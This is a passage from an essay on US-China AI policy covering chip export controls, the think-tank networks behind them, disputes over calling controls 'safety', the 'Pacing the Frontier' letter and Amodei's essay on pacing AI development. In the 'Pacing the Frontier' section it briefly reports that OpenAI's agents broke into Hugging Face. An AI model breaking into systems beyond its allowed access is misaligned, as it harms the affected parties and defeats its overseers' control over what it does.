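Other people reject a hawkish policy because they think it won't work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that domestic regulation is the better tool. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can't Export Control the Future*, is just as sceptical of export controls, but also criticises Anthropic and others for relying on centralised governance. So people who doubt export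 controls may favour more domestic regulation or less, depending on how much they trust the regulator.

People within the same institution sometimes disagree too. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a strong defence of chip controls, but Sebastian Mallaby, one of its fellows, wrote after visiting China that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

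### Who was behind the 2022 chip controls?

The October 2022 chip controls still divide safety advocates, partly because people from their own circles helped bring them about. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had studied such controls for years. Its *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* compared possible limits on software, algorithms, data, chips and chip-making machines, and concluded that the machines were the most promising target. In September 2020 Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress to work with American allies to restrict exports of those machines.

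According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the 2022 controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. Much of the money in this network came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation funded CSET and RAND, which Matheny went on to lead, and helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

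People who worried about catastrophic risks from AI clearly had influence, but it is much less clear that the controls depended on them. In 2020, the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology, for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. The National Security Commission on AI, which recommended tighter controls in 2021, included Matheny but also many people from industry and security. The US government justified the 2022 rules on military grounds, such as China's use of supercomputers to design weapons.

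The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises American policy, claims that AI alignment circles first popularised the idea of computing power as a chokepoint. That may be true of AI computing specifically. But an official who wanted to slow Chinese missile design could have seen that China depended on foreign chips without any theory of alignment.

Supporters of the controls had many motives, and Helen Toner of CSET told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal. She thought this was partly because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support without anyone saying how they would know it had succeeded. Without an agreed goal, the controls are still hard to judge. A seven-month lag in model quality matters a great deal if the goal was to buy time for safety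 research, but it is weak evidence of whether the controls worked if the goal was to keep AI out of Chinese weapons.

### The effective altruists' argument

The effective altruists who argued online about the 2024 commission's Manhattan Project proposal also asked whether their own policy staff had encouraged it. One participant repeated a rumour that a large share of the policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several leaders basically agreed with what Leopold Aschenbrenner had written about China. The participant gave no sources, thought the rumour about as likely to be false as true, and asked the leaders to explain their views.

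Another participant remembered the opposite, that CSET was known for opposing escalation and that its early research had shown China's AI to be less advanced than people in Washington believed. This participant found the export controls harder to classify, because they set China back without pushing American AI forward. The first participant replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness. They are, in the usual sense of the word, but wanting to slow China down is different from wanting the United States to speed up, and the commission wanted both.

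The written record also suggests that some people at CSET wanted both to restrict technology exports and to cooperate with China. In March 2021 testimony, CSET researcher Saif Khan advised the Senate to control technology exports tightly and to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Some participants thought the policy staff had become more hawkish than other effective altruists, and they offered two explanations. Washington may have changed the staff, because it is unpopular there to say that AI will be enormously powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China, and people who needed influence may have stopped saying it. Or the staff may have kept their views while other effective altruists became less hawkish. One participant recalled that, shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the mainstream view among effective altruists was that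 China had to be beaten. Both explanations are impressions, and both could be partly right.

RAND, which critics often list among the hawks, has also looked for ways to work with China. Its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that help with safety can make a rival bolder. American officials once considered giving Pakistan locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They worried that Pakistan would then feel safe keeping its weapons closer to launch, which might have raised the overall risk. An AI developer with better safety measures might likewise move faster, or trust its models with more dangerous work.

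Even the way safety advocates write about China has caused arguments. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticises a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for encouraging readers to think in terms of conflict. The essay opens with a sentence listing China's efforts to keep its access to chips: smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in its own industry. Only the smuggling is illegal, but listing all three together makes the other two sound illegal as well.

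### Should export controls count as AI safety?

Zilan Qian argued against treating export controls as AI safety work in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, her central claim was that mixing up the two damages the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She described American researchers who told Chinese acquaintances about their work on export controls and seemed to expect support or even help.

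According to the reply, this does happen and is foolish, but the cause is a mistake in reasoning. The researchers think everybody should support export controls because everybody wants to avoid extinction, the spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely, and the controls slow that spread. This reasoning leaves out who gets to keep the technology. A Chinese researcher can agree that fewer people should control powerful AI and still object if all of those people are American.

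On this view, the controls make the world safer but create winners and losers, much like efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The best policy would combine limits on technology with cooperation on safety. Limits alone would be second best, and cooperation alone would be worst. Different organisations can do the two jobs, so a Chinese lab can build trust with METR, for instance, even if it resents RAND.

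The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. The treaty also recognises China as one of five nuclear powers. The chip controls offer China no comparable bargain, which is one reason it is unlikely to see them as a shared safety measure.

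The author concedes a good deal to Qian. The author thinks current models are well below the level at which safety would require stopping Chinese companies from building them, so controls that do this obstruct cooperation for little benefit. The essay suggests banning all chip sales to China while letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power abroad, with checks for dangerous uses. The American government could cut off access later if it needed to. It has since done roughly the reverse by approving sales of the H200 chip and, in November 2026, restricting rentals of computing power.

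Part of the disagreement is only about whether to call export controls "safety" measures, which doesn't affect whether they reduce the risk of catastrophe. But Qian's advice seems right even if the reply is correct about everything else. If a policy makes one country safer partly by making another weaker, people in the weaker country will distrust the next thing labeled "safety", including tests and incident reports that would help them too.

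Some evidence suggests that the damage is limited. In January 2026 Amodei, already one of the best-known supporters of chip controls, published a long essay on the risks of AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that an influential Chinese technology account summarised the essay faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". Chinese readers could evidently take his warnings seriously while rejecting his policy. Officials who have to negotiate with Americans may be less forgiving than readers of technology news.

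One effective altruist raised a separate objection, that controls make a deal harder even if they offend nobody. If China won't accept a deal that keeps it behind, then the better the controls work, the larger the lead American leaders would have to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first major limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Supporters of controls can answer that China has less reason to negotiate with a country it expects to overtake. A single case from the Cold War doesn't settle the question, because it fits several explanations.

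### Allies on chips, opponents on rules

Safety advocates have had some of their biggest successes in Washington alongside people who oppose them on regulation. Astral Codex Ten mentions a Washington Examiner article that said effective altruists in Washington were responsible for some of the strongest bills to protect America's AI lead, under both Biden and Trump. China hawks wanted the same bills for military reasons. Nvidia was the main opponent of both groups.

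Safety advocates and China hawks can work together as long as a policy only restricts China. The alliance breaks down when a rule might slow American developers, because a hawk who supports chip controls to protect the American lead has the same reason to oppose a licensing law. Safety advocates then need other partners. Republicans who care about states' rights, such as Ron DeSantis, have helped them oppose preemption of state AI laws. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatures, including those of religious leaders and prominent figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

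Politicians who support both regulation and engagement have faced more criticism. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and that the head of the American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November Bessent himself was promoting an exchange of safety tests with China.

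Working with hawks may hurt advocates of AI safety inside China. The White House published its AI Action Plan during an international AI conference in Shanghai. According to Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Alexander hopes American safety laws will have the opposite effect and give cautious people in Beijing more room to argue their case. Both effects are plausible, but China's own reasons for regulating AI or leaving it alone would matter much more.

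### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

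Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used the race with China to argue for nearly everything it wanted from the White House.

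The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on company sizes from LinkedIn. These percentages are a minimum for support and can't show what most employees think, since some who agreed may not have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs.

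The Next Web reported that the economist Christian Catalini, a critic of the letter, asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. This would be a strong objection to a pause by American companies alone, but the letter is a call for an international effort, because its signatories agree that slowing down alone is too risky for anyone. The letter includes no plan for getting China to join. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, because other countries would follow.

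Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' companies "could just stop". He is partly right, since OpenAI paused some of its own training after the break-in, which shows that competition doesn't make every pause impossible. But a company that stops can't make its rivals stop. If OpenAI had stopped for a year, its own models would not have become more dangerous, but Google and Anthropic would probably have taken its customers and kept developing their own models.

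Other critics suspected the big companies of trying to keep smaller competitors out. The letter proposes no specific rule, so nobody can tell yet whom it would hurt. A cap on the largest training runs would mostly restrain the leading companies, while a permit system could protect them. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, which gives them a reason to prefer permits.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was too mild. It opens by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing and then announce that it could improve people's commutes. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help much once AI systems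 were improving themselves. Mowshowitz shares some of his worries but thinks many of the most important signatories would have refused to sign a stronger letter. He is probably right. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how to treat China could all accept the vague wording, but they may split again when someone proposes an actual limit.

The industry was already divided that week over open-weight models, which Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had just backed in a different letter. Anthropic didn't sign that letter, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The company said it had never asked for a ban on open weights but feared that authoritarian states would build more powerful models than America's. Meta's leaders also differed with each other. Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed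 "Pacing the Frontier".

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of AI development, and that governments then cooperate across borders. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed to match the promise and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

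The order of the steps addresses part of Sinofsky's complaint, because a company can let evaluators in without losing much time to its rivals. Coordinating speed is harder, because companies that agree with each other to release products more slowly may break antitrust law, as an OpenAI researcher had already noted when signing the July letter. They would probably need the government's permission, and the government wasn't interested. Trump responded that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

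Beijing rejected the essay too. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy, thinks China takes the risks seriously and is planning a lot of regulation. But she says it won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Amodei's essay gave it that impression by asking for tighter chip controls as well as cooperation. A Chinese official could agree with everything Amodei wrote about misalignment and still see no reason to help keep China behind the United States.

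China rejected Amodei's terms but still agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States later that month. However, Schaefer argues that while a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models, its behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that it would close itself off instead of sharing what had happened. The new incident channel might then carry reports of small failures but not serious ones.
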